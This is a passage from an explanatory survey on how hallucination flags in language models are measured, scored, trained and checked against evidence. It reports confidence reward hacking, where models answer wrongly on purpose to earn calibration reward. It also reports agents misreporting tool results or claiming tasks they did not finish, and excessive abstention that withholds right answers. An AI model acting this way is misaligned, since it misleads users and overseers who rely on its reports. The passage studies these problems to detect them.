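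Like stated confidence, these signals need a threshold before anyone can count flags, and the choice of threshold affects recall and specificity. We can calculate both for per-token entropy from Mason and Anand's accuracy figures if we assume that every error found by checking was corrected.

| Share of responses flagged | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 95% | 59% |
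| 20% | 45% | 88% | 55% |
| 30% | 60% | 79% | 48% |

The true error rate is 24.2% in every row. The flag rate is the share that the researchers decided to check, so it would be the same for a model that made no errors. To compare models, an evaluator has to fix the threshold, such as an entropy of 1, and let the number of flags vary. Mason and Anand warn that a threshold chosen on their questions, half of which have no answer, will not transfer directly to ordinary use.

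The Rogan–Gladen correction still works, but only with the recall and specificity for the threshold in use. If an evaluator flagged 30% of these responses but corrected the count with the recall and specificity for a threshold that flags 10%, the estimated error rate would be about 130%.

Well-calibrated scores can be used to estimate an error rate without a threshold. If a detector gives three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 of being right, the expected number of errors is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9, an error rate of 30%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores. It limits how far off the estimated error rate can be on the test data. On trivia, Gnosis had a calibration error of 0.05 for the two 4B models and 0.17 for gpt-oss-20B, so its estimates could be off by up to 5 and 17 percentage points.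 Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, and in Amit and colleagues' tests, the adjustment that gave the best-calibrated probabilities made the scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

The choice of signal also depends on access and computation. Agreement works with any model that returns text, but it requires ten or twenty extra answers and many comparisons between them. Per-token entropy adds only about 2.4% to the computation, but the evaluator needs the model's token probabilities. Activation classifiers are also fast once trained, but they require labelled answers and access to the network. Mason and Anand note that early services such as GPT-3 offered token probabilities, while the most advanced models now typically return only text.

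An outside evaluator who can't see a closed model's token probabilities or activations can partly make up for this by running its text through an open model. Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA's token probabilities to check GPT-3's text, but they worked noticeably worse than GPT-3's own. Activation classifiers seem to transfer better, since Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model can reliably detect hallucinations in text by others.

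## How instructions, scoring and training change what a model flags

The person running a detector chooses its threshold, but when a model flags its own answers, the threshold is inside the model, and instructions, scoring rules and training can all change it. The same model can flag almost none of its answers or more than half of them, with no change in its factual knowledge.

### When an answer is worth the risk

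Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues point out that the same threshold applies if wrong answers lose no points and abstaining earns t points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t points for a right answer and deducts t for a wrong one, so the expected score for answering is p − t, where p is the probability that the answer is right.

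The rule affects how a model uses its probabilities but doesn't correct them. A model that assigns 90% probability to a wrong birthday for Ben would still give that birthday when the penalty for an error is 3 points.

A hypothetical model shows how much the penalty alone can change the flags. Its confidence in each answer always equals its chance of being right. Out of 100 questions, that chance is 95% on 40 questions, 80% on 20, 60% on 20 and 20% on the last 20. If the model answered everything, 30 answers would be wrong. The table counts each abstention as a flag.

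| Penalty L | Threshold t | Flag rate | Flag recall | Flag specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 53% | 94% |
| 3 | 75% | 40% | 80% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 60% | 93% | 54% |

The model follows the best possible policy in every row, but its flag rate never equals the 30% of answers that would be wrong, and its recall and specificity change with the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that the vast majority grade answers as simply right or wrong, so an abstention earns the same zero as an error. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may still score below an answer of fair quality that contains hallucinations. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to choose the ones that guess.

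### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how errors will be scored. They tested this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four models, all since superseded. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

The table shows what this check did when the prompt included nothing about scoring. We calculated the shares of wrong answers and abstentions from the published scores, so they could be off by a point or two.

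| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude, which already abstained often. It also lowered every model's accuracy, because some of the withheld answers were right. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore have a reason not to use it.

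The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. With the rule stated, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, where abstaining is pointless, the model used the second step to pick the better of its two answers.

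Stating the penalty raised scores even without the check. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, models abstained more as the threshold in the prompt increased.

The four models abstained far too rarely. Without the check, all of them had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by always abstaining, which scores zero. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. At a penalty of 9, the threshold was 90%, and fewer than 90% were right.

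The largest change came from an instruction to guess. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the plain questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When told to make its best guess, it abstained on 1.5%, answered 21.8% correctly and got 76.7% wrong.

The instruction removed nearly all of the model's abstentions, which had been fairly good flags. Comparing the results with and without the instruction gives a rough estimate of what those abstentions withheld. If the instruction changed only whether the model answered, abstentions on the plain questions had caught 73% of its potential errors (55.9 of 76.7 points) and withheld 27% of its potential right answers (5.8 of 21.8 points).

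### Penalties that models ignore

Other researchers found that models responded much less to stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The prompts stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100, allowed abstention and asked the models to maximise their expected score. Abstentions remained extremely rare, and the scores quickly fell below those of a model that always abstains. Kalai and colleagues may have found a larger response because they used SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, and models may abstain more readily when they don't know a fact than when they can't solve a problem.

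Models may ignore the penalty for wrong answers even when they report useful doubts. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compares whether a model answers with whether its stated confidence justifies answering. On difficult questions with high penalties, models often answered when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. Scores improved significantly when the researchers applied the right threshold to the stated confidence to decide which questions the model should answer.

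An evaluator can use the same remedy if the confidence numbers are informative enough. The same rule then applies to every model, regardless of how readily each one abstains on its own.

Two evaluators who word a request differently can get very different flag rates from the same model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites experiments in which an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama 3 8B decline most questions, and in which an added "Unknown" option inflated abstention on true-or-false questions. In another experiment it cites, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

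### Hedges that nobody asked for

If the prompt doesn't ask for flags, an evaluator can only count the doubts a model expresses unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions and asked only for accurate and concise answers. Each question had a complete version and one missing a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", which leaves out Geronimo's name.

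The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers (the recall of hedges as flags) and 11.1% of their right ones (a specificity of 88.9%), which gives a Youden's index (J) of only 0.14. Recall ranged from 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 39.2% for Gemma 4 31B. When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they had to guess what the question meant, but they hedged their wrong guesses only slightly more often than their wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance.

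Counting hedges is also partly subjective. At first, the two people who classified the answers agreed only moderately on how much uncertainty each answer expressed. They agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring uncertainty again.

Some models hedge almost everything. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) measures hedging in the text that models write while reasoning towards an answer. A Gemini model hedged in 99.1% of these texts and a Claude model in 46.7%. Across all seven models, answers were right 96.1% of the time when the reasoning contained no hedges. But if we counted any hedge as a flag, Gemini's and Claude's flag rates would reflect their habits of expression at least as much as their errors.

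### Training a model to abstain

Training can change these habits more permanently. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model trained this way can learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

Developers can instead reward abstention through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *TIAR* (2026) points out that under a common reward scheme of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. Raising the reward for abstaining raises that threshold, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large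 Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, take another approach, called VeriFY, which teaches a model to question its own answer before deciding whether to give it. They build each training example in five steps:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
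2. A larger model writes a related question that probes this answer, for instance by rephrasing the original.
3. The first model answers the related question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, with the related question and answer in view.
5. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

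The training data comes from trivia questions with known answers. The researchers kept an example only if the first answer was right and the judge found agreement, or if it was wrong and the judge found disagreement. They then trained the model to write the whole sequence itself. Because the examples contain false answers, the model can read those passages but is not trained to repeat them.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on new trivia questions. It compares VeriFY with training the model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong, and with a rule that makes the untrained model abstain when its repeated answers disagree. We counted abstentions as flags to calculate flag recall and specificity.

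| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained, though originally right | Other abstentions | Flag recall | Flag specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5% | 40.5% | – | 4.0% | – | – |
| Trained to abstain on past errors | 33.5% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 38.5% | 87% | 60% |
| Abstains when answers disagree | 14.8% | 1.7% | 40.6% | 42.8% | 96% | 27% |
| VeriFY | 50.0% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 28.0% | 67% | 86% |

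The rule based on disagreement clearly caused excessive flagging. It reduced wrong answers to 1.7% of questions, but the model withheld almost three quarters of the answers it had originally got right. The larger Gemma 2 9B lost only three points of accuracy under the same rule. Altinisik and colleagues observe that small Qwen and Llama models often fail to check reliably whether answers agree.

VeriFY left more errors than either alternative but kept far more right answers. Its abstentions were less reliable on harder questions from other collections. On one of these collections, HotpotQA, training raised the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were right, excluding abstentions, from 44% to 56%, so 44% of the trained model's unflagged answers were still wrong.

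A model also seems to need training examples based on its own knowledge. Gemma 2 9B abstained on 16% of the trivia questions after training on its own examples, but on only 1.5% after training on examples from a Qwen model. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that the two model families represent uncertainty differently internally. A simpler possibility is that the Qwen examples reflect the limits of Qwen's knowledge, which differ from Gemma's.

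### Training for doubt about single claims

VeriFY makes one decision per question, but a single answer, such as a biography, may contain 20 sound claims and 5 invented ones. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) used a three-stage method called CURE to train Llama 3.1 8B to list each claim with its own confidence number.

The model first learns the format from about 3,000 examples. An automatic checker called VeriScore compares each claim in these examples with evidence from a search. A larger model then corrects the confidence numbers, giving more than 0.8 to supported claims, about 0.5 when the evidence is inconclusive and almost 0 to unsupported claims. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write relevant claims that a checker can verify.

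The second stage trains only the confidence numbers, by using pairs of responses that make identical claims. One response has the model's original confidence numbers and the other has corrected ones, and the model learns to prefer the corrected version.

In the third stage, each supported claim earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points and each unsupported one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if its chance of being supported is above 60%. This is the answer-or-abstain rule with a penalty of 1.5, applied to every claim. The reward affects only the words of the claims, so the model can't increase it by changing its confidence numbers.

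After training, CURE drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8 and writes the final answer from the rest. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers, VeriScore found support for 90.2% of CURE's claims, compared with 74.5% for the original model. For biographies, the share rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. That is still below the minimum of 80% expected if the confidence numbers were well calibrated, though some of the unsupported claims may be true but too obscure for the search to confirm.

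The model's ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones improved less. On FactBench, a set of questions likely to cause hallucinations, the AUC rose from 0.541 for the original model's token probabilities to 0.667 for CURE's confidence. For biographies it fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676, so more accurate claims don't necessarily come with better flags.

Liu and Wang also tried training accuracy and confidence with a single reward. Accuracy on FactBench was almost as high as CURE's (83.9% compared with 84.4%), but about 95% of the confidence numbers were above 0.9. As the model learned to make more correct claims, it could earn most of the reward by being confident about every claim. Flagging claims with confidence below 0.9 would have flagged about 5% of them, regardless of how many were false.

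Dropping doubtful claims also removes some true ones. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, 20 of them true, and the cut-off leaves 12, 11 of them true. Accuracy rises from 67% to 92%, but the reader loses nine true claims. To measure this loss, Liu and Wang compared the answers with lists of facts that a good answer should contain. They report that CURE and the original model cover a similar share of these facts. Raising either the training penalty or the confidence cut-off increases accuracy but reduces coverage, and raising the penalty from 0.6 to 1 made the model noticeably too cautious.

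### Good scores from bad flags

A developer who knows how an evaluator will score flags can raise the score without improving the flags. Model A from the earlier examples makes 1,000 claims, 200 of them false. It flags 100 of the false claims and 40 of the true ones. The table compares these flags with three strategies that require no knowledge.

| Strategy | Flag rate | Unflagged errors, as a share of all claims | Flag recall | Flag specificity |
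|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's own flags | 14% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Flag half at random | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

If the evaluator counts only unflagged errors, flagging everything earns a perfect score, and flagging at random does as well as model A's own flags. Reporting specificity alongside unflagged errors exposes both strategies, because it shows how many true claims the model flagged. If the evaluator treats the flag rate as the hallucination rate, flagging nothing earns a perfect score. Reporting the error rate among unflagged claims exposes that strategy, since 20% of them would be false. Recall and specificity together expose all three strategies, because they add up to 100% whenever the flags are unrelated to which claims are false.

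A real signal can come close to the last row. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a task in which models place pieces with help from a human partner. A rule that hedged whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also hedged 41% to 48% of the right ones. That rule is only a little better than hedging half of the placements at random.

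Recall and specificity don't measure what a model leaves out. A model trained to omit every claim it is unsure of might score very well on both for the few claims it still makes. An evaluator therefore also needs the number of true claims in the answers, or the share of all questions answered correctly.

A model can also raise its recall by making errors that are easy to flag. If model A added 200 obviously false claims and flagged them all, its recall would rise from 50% to 75% and its specificity would stay at 95%. But the share of its claims that are false, flagged or not, would rise from 20% to 33%, so reporting this share with recall would reveal the added errors.

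Training can unintentionally encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose and report low confidence in them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Suppose training rewards only accurate confidence, using the Brier score. A model that states confidence c loses (1 − c)² points if its answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model does best by stating 0.6, which gives an expected loss of 0.24. But it can reduce the loss to almost nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence close to zero.

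Adding one point for each right answer removes this incentive. An honest model with a probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p², which is always more than the zero it could get from a deliberate error. If the confidence term counts three times as much as correctness, the incentive returns, because the expected reward at p = 0.6 is 0.6 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.12. Tan, Lin and colleagues found that models trained with badly designed rewards learn to answer some questions wrongly in this way.

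They also prove that a safe reward can be built from the answer-or-abstain rule. Stating a confidence of 0.7 means answering at every threshold up to 70% and abstaining above it. A reward that averages the scores over many thresholds encourages the model to answer as well as it can and to report its confidence honestly. The Brier reward plus one point is one such average, weighted toward lower thresholds.

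## Checking flags against outside evidence

An evaluator can't calculate flag recall or specificity without first finding out which claims are false. A mathematics problem has an answer key, but a paragraph about a local library or a heart condition doesn't, so a person or another model has to look for evidence. Sometimes no evidence exists, or the checker misreads it. Either problem can distort the measured hallucination rate and make the flags look more or less accurate than they are.

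### From an answer to a verdict on each claim

Most automatic fact checks follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "It opened in 1912" becomes "The Harlow Street Library opened in 1912".
2. Drop anything that no evidence could settle, such as opinions.
3. Search for evidence about each remaining claim.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unresolved.
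5. Compare these verdicts with the model's flags, which the checker should not see beforehand.

FActScore, from 2023, applied this method to biographies. Its score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so a claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention lowers the score as much as a claim that Wikipedia contradicts.

SAFE, from 2024, uses Google instead. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model makes five searches for each claim, reads the short snippets Google returns and decides whether they support the claim. SAFE leaves out claims that are irrelevant to the question but counts unresolved claims as not supported.

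VeriScore, the checker that Liu and Wang used to train CURE, extracts only claims that evidence could in principle settle, which keeps opinions out of the total. But it counts a claim as unsupported even when the search results are inconclusive.

### One answer, two rates

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary library: "The Harlow Street Library opened in 1912. Its architect, Edith Marsh, also designed the town hall. The reading room, one of the loveliest in the county, originally had 40 desks and green walls. The library closed in 1987 and reopened in 1994 after a local campaign." The model marks the number of desks and the color of the walls as unverified. The checker drops the opinion about loveliness and looks up all eight factual claims.

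| Claim | Evidence | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1912 | Supported | No |
| Edith Marsh designed the library | Supported | No |
| Marsh designed the town hall | Contradicted | No |
| The reading room originally had 40 desks | Unresolved | Yes |
| The reading room originally had green walls | Unresolved | Yes |
| The library closed in 1987 | Supported | No |
| It reopened in 1994 | Supported | No |
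| A local campaign led to the reopening | Unresolved | No |

If unresolved claims count as hallucinations, as they do in all three methods, the hallucination rate is 4 out of 8, or 50%. If only contradicted claims count, it is 1 out of 8, or 12.5%. An evaluator could also leave unresolved claims out of the total, which gives 1 out of 5, or 20%.

The flags' precision and recall change even more. If unresolved claims count as false, both flags are correct, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. If only the contradicted claim counts as false, both flags are wrong, so precision and recall are zero.

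This is likely to happen with real answers too, because obscure details are hard for a model to learn and for a checker to look up. A sensible model will therefore flag many of the claims that its checker can't resolve. Until someone finds a floor plan or an old newspaper report, the evaluator can say only that between 12.5% and 50% of the claims are false.

### Making the model name its sources

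HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, asks models to cite a source for their factual claims so that a checker can find the evidence and leave fewer claims unresolved. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each about legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another model continues each conversation with two follow-up questions.

SAFE reads only search snippets, so it can miss evidence deep inside a document. The HalluHard judge can download whole web pages and PDFs and select up to about 1,500 words of relevant text from them. If that isn't enough to decide, it searches again, up to five times in all.

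The judge checks whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but describes the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper stresses that the reference answers should not change over time.

The table shows the hallucination rates that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026 for two models, with and without web search. Newer models have since replaced both.

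| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Search lowered the average rate across the four subjects from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. These averages mix two kinds of rate, because the programming figures are the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or similar error, while the others are shares of claims. For the three subjects with citations, the average fell from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 71% to 31% for Claude.

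Search eliminated most invented or incorrect references. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But about 46% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims still cited a real source that did not support them. Fan and colleagues note that models could not open PDFs from the links they found, which makes it hard to confirm what a paper says. Claude cited more encyclopedias and fewer papers than GPT did, so part of its advantage may come from choosing sources that were easier to read.

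HalluHard measures whether a reader who followed the citations would find support for the claims, so its hallucination rate is not the share of claims that are false. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. The judge extracts only claims that come with a reference, so a false statement with no citation may never enter the total.

On subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as models answered follow-up questions, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the questions became narrower. An evaluator who checks only first answers may therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate for longer conversations.

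Fan and colleagues also compared questions about invented artworks and papers with questions about real but obscure ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate about the real ones. They may have recognised the real names but lacked the details, as in the Karpathy example. If so, tests with invented names, such as the one with imaginary microbes, overestimate how often models will flag their errors about real but obscure things.

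### How often the checker is wrong

Evaluators often treat an automatic checker's verdicts as the truth. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested how far that is justified. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims, compared each claim with five passages from the European guidelines, and judged it supported, refuted or unverifiable. The researchers repeated the whole process three times with each of four ways of retrieving the passages.

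They then reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had refuted, counting a claim again each time it recurred.

| What the review found | Refuted claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 8% |
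| The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Only the 284 claims in the first row count as true hallucinations in the study. The checker's precision was 44.7% when it searched large blocks of text from all the guidelines. It rose to 50.6% with smaller blocks taken only from the relevant section of the right guideline. So even with the best retrieval method, about half of the claims the checker refuted were not hallucinations.

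The checker also missed errors. A doctor reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five mistakes. One answer gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of the guideline's 170. The sample deliberately included claims that a second checker had disputed. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274 (95% interval 95 to 963).

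If these counts cover the same answers as the 606 refutations, the answers contained about 736 hallucinations, of which the checker caught 284 (39%) and missed about 452. Given the interval for the missed errors, the checker's recall could be from 23% to 75%. Only 284 claims were both refuted and hallucinated, although the 606 refutations are quite close in number to the estimated 736 hallucinations.

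A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These shares overstate recall, because an error counted as "known" only if the checker had refuted it at least once. Each run also seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some errors may have been missing from a run because the model did not make them that time.

The researchers used GPT-5.4, the model that had written the answers, as a second checker and gave it the same guideline passages. It rejected 82% of the 284 true hallucinations. This is much better than Gemma did from memory, though another model had already noticed all of these errors. GPT-5.4 also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the review had judged correct. Both models may have misread the guideline in the same way, or the review may have been too lenient. The doctor confirmed the "true hallucination"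 labels, but the study describes no such confirmation for the "checker error" labels.

A wrong verdict does more damage when a system acts on it. Here, GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, which introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers. In some of those 17 cases, the checker had refuted a correct claim and the rewrite made it wrong.

### When the checker already has the answer

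In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the replies himself, since he knows his own life better than any search engine does. He is a software researcher, not a celebrity, so the task resembles a question about an ordinary professional. Thirteen of the models made no factual errors, but others invented awards, universities and a birth date.

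A judge this well informed leaves almost no claim unresolved. But the test covers one person and one question, and it counts errors rather than calculating an error rate. The longest biography was eight times as long as the shortest, so a model could do well by saying very little.

Monperrus then gave five models a list of all the false statements he had found and had them search each biography for these statements. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reached an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision and recall:

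F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Its precision was 98.7% and its recall 87.5%. The weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 0.29.

These scores measure how well a model can match a text to a list of known errors. As Monperrus points out, this method can't detect a new hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best judge when it had the list, but it had made four mistakes when it wrote the biography without the list, including a wrong year for his doctorate and a research post at a university where he had not held one. Several of its mistakes were of the same kinds as those on the list.

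Models that check political claims show a similar gap. In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models judged claims with and without relevant summaries of articles by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The best setup had a macro F1 score (F1 averaged over the possible verdicts) of 0.90 with the summaries and 0.27 without. Many of the summaries probably contained the fact-checkers' conclusions, so the experiment shows how well models can use an existing fact check. It is weaker evidence of how they would judge a claim that nobody has investigated.

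### True, but too recent

A model without current evidence may reject a true claim because it describes something that happened after the model was trained. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case at Workloft, a small company that uses AI to filter the news. On 29 August 2026, the filter picked out Anthropic's announcement of a shared standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. According to the announcement, an agent had cut the time needed to reset a quantum computer's laser from 150 seconds to 6.

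Next, the company marked the story as a probable hallucination because it didn't sound like Anthropic and the laser seemed too strange to be real. The original web page showed that the announcement was genuine. Churchill argues that "this looks made up" reflects the limits of a model's knowledge and doesn't show whether a claim is true.

This single anecdote can't show how often such mistakes happen, but they would be a serious problem when comparing models. A newer model's training data covers more recent events. If an older model judged the newer model's claims without outside sources, it could mark true claims about those events as false, which would inflate the newer model's measured hallucination rate.

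A checker can also make the opposite mistake and accept outdated claims if it uses an outdated edition of a guideline. Some claims in the cardiology study were refuted only because they followed a different edition. An evaluator can avoid both problems by recording the date of the evidence and treating claims about events after that date as unresolved until someone looks them up.

### When people disagree

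Human checkers are usually the standard for judging automatic ones, but they don't always agree with each other. To test the HalluHard judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed on whether the reference was right for 93.5% of the claims, and on whether it supported the claim for 92.5%.

Fan and colleagues compared the automatic judges' verdicts with the labels the two people settled on. The HalluHard judge matched these labels for 97.0% of references and 87.9% of contents, while SAFE matched them for 94.0% and 81.8%. The six-percentage-point difference on content comes from only about seven claims.

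Agreement of 92.5% can hide large differences when errors are rare. Suppose two people each mark 10% of claims as false and agree on 92.5% of all claims. They disagree on the other 7.5%, so each has marked 3.75% that the other accepted, and both marked only 6.25%. A model that flagged exactly the claims the first person marked would have 100% recall measured against that person's labels but only 62.5% against the other's.

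Researchers often correct for agreement by chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, the two people would agree on 82% of the claims by chance, so kappa is (0.925 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.58. If both had marked half the claims as false, the same 92.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.85. The two automatic checkers in the cardiology study agreed on 74.2% of claims, with a kappa of 0.51.

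Even someone who knows all the facts can count errors differently on different occasions. Monperrus counts eight incorrect facts from GPT-4 in his discussion but seven in his ranking. He may have counted a statement with two mistakes as one error in one place and as two in the other. An evaluator can reduce such differences by settling the list of claims before anyone judges them, and by reporting where the judges disagreed.

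### Checks that need little judgment

Some claims require much less interpretation. If a model cites a paper, a checker can look up its title, authors and year in a catalogue. The answer is close to a yes or no, although a failed search doesn't always prove that the paper doesn't exist, since the catalogue may be incomplete or the title slightly different. Whether the paper says what the model claims is harder to check, because someone has to read it. Accordingly, HalluHard's human and automatic checkers agreed more often about references than about content.

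An AI agent's claims about its own actions are even simpler to check. An agent uses tools, such as an email search or a web browser. If it reports "You have three emails from Alice", the software that runs the tools can record whether the search took place and how many emails it found.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) turns these records into receipts. After each tool call, the software saves the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as the sender's name, then signs the record with a secret key. The model can't forge a receipt because it never sees the key. When the model writes its reply, it labels each claim with its origin, such as direct tool output or inference, and names the supporting receipt. A program compares the claims with the receipts in less than 15 milliseconds.

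Basu tested the system on 1,200 replies with one of six kinds of planted error, and on 600 replies without errors.

| Planted error | Main check | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| The model refers to a tool call that never took place | Look up the receipt | 94.2% |
| The model reports finding nothing, although the tool returned results | Compare with the number of results | 91.3% |
| The model changes a fact, such as a name or price | Compare with the recorded facts | 89.1% |
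| The model reports the wrong number of results | Compare with the number of results | 87.6% |
| The model presents an inference as direct tool output | Rely partly on the model's own label | 82.3% |
| The model cites a web page it never opened | Try to open the page | 78.4% |

Detection was weaker for inferences because it depends partly on the model labelling them honestly. If a reply says "Alice is worried about the deadline" and the model labels this as tool output, the program can only compare the claim roughly with the recorded facts. A model that labelled every inference as tool output could often avoid detection, but it could not produce a receipt for a search that never happened. Web pages were even harder to check, because a site may block the program or change its content.

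Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates in the table average 87%, and the two figures should match because each kind of error had the same number of examples. The system also raised false alarms on 4% of error-free replies. All the errors were planted, and real ones may be less clear-cut. A receipt proves only what a tool returned, so a claim can match its receipt and still be false if the tool was wrong.

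About 92% of replies from Claude included the required labels, compared with 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open models. The system treats every claim in an unlabelled reply as "ungrounded", meaning that no tool output supports it. Counting ungrounded claims would therefore partly measure how well a model follows formatting instructions. It would also be a poor way to count falsehoods, because 71.2% of the claims marked as ungrounded were correct, compared with 98.7% of those marked as fully verified.

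Receipts show individual actions, but an agent may carry out every step and still fail at the task. It might report that it has booked a table when the restaurant's page shows no booking. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that one earlier automatic judge wrongly passed at least 45% of failed tasks, and another at least 22%. The first judge had agreed with people on 85.3% of the tasks in its original test, so that result was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

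Their own system wrongly marked between 1% and 8% of failures as successes. It lists what the task requires without looking at what the agent did. For each requirement, it finds the most relevant screenshots and gives them more weight than the agent's account. This reduces the need to trust the agent but still requires judgment about what counts as success. In another collection of agent tasks, experts agreed with each other only 89.3% of the time.

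### Asking the same questions again

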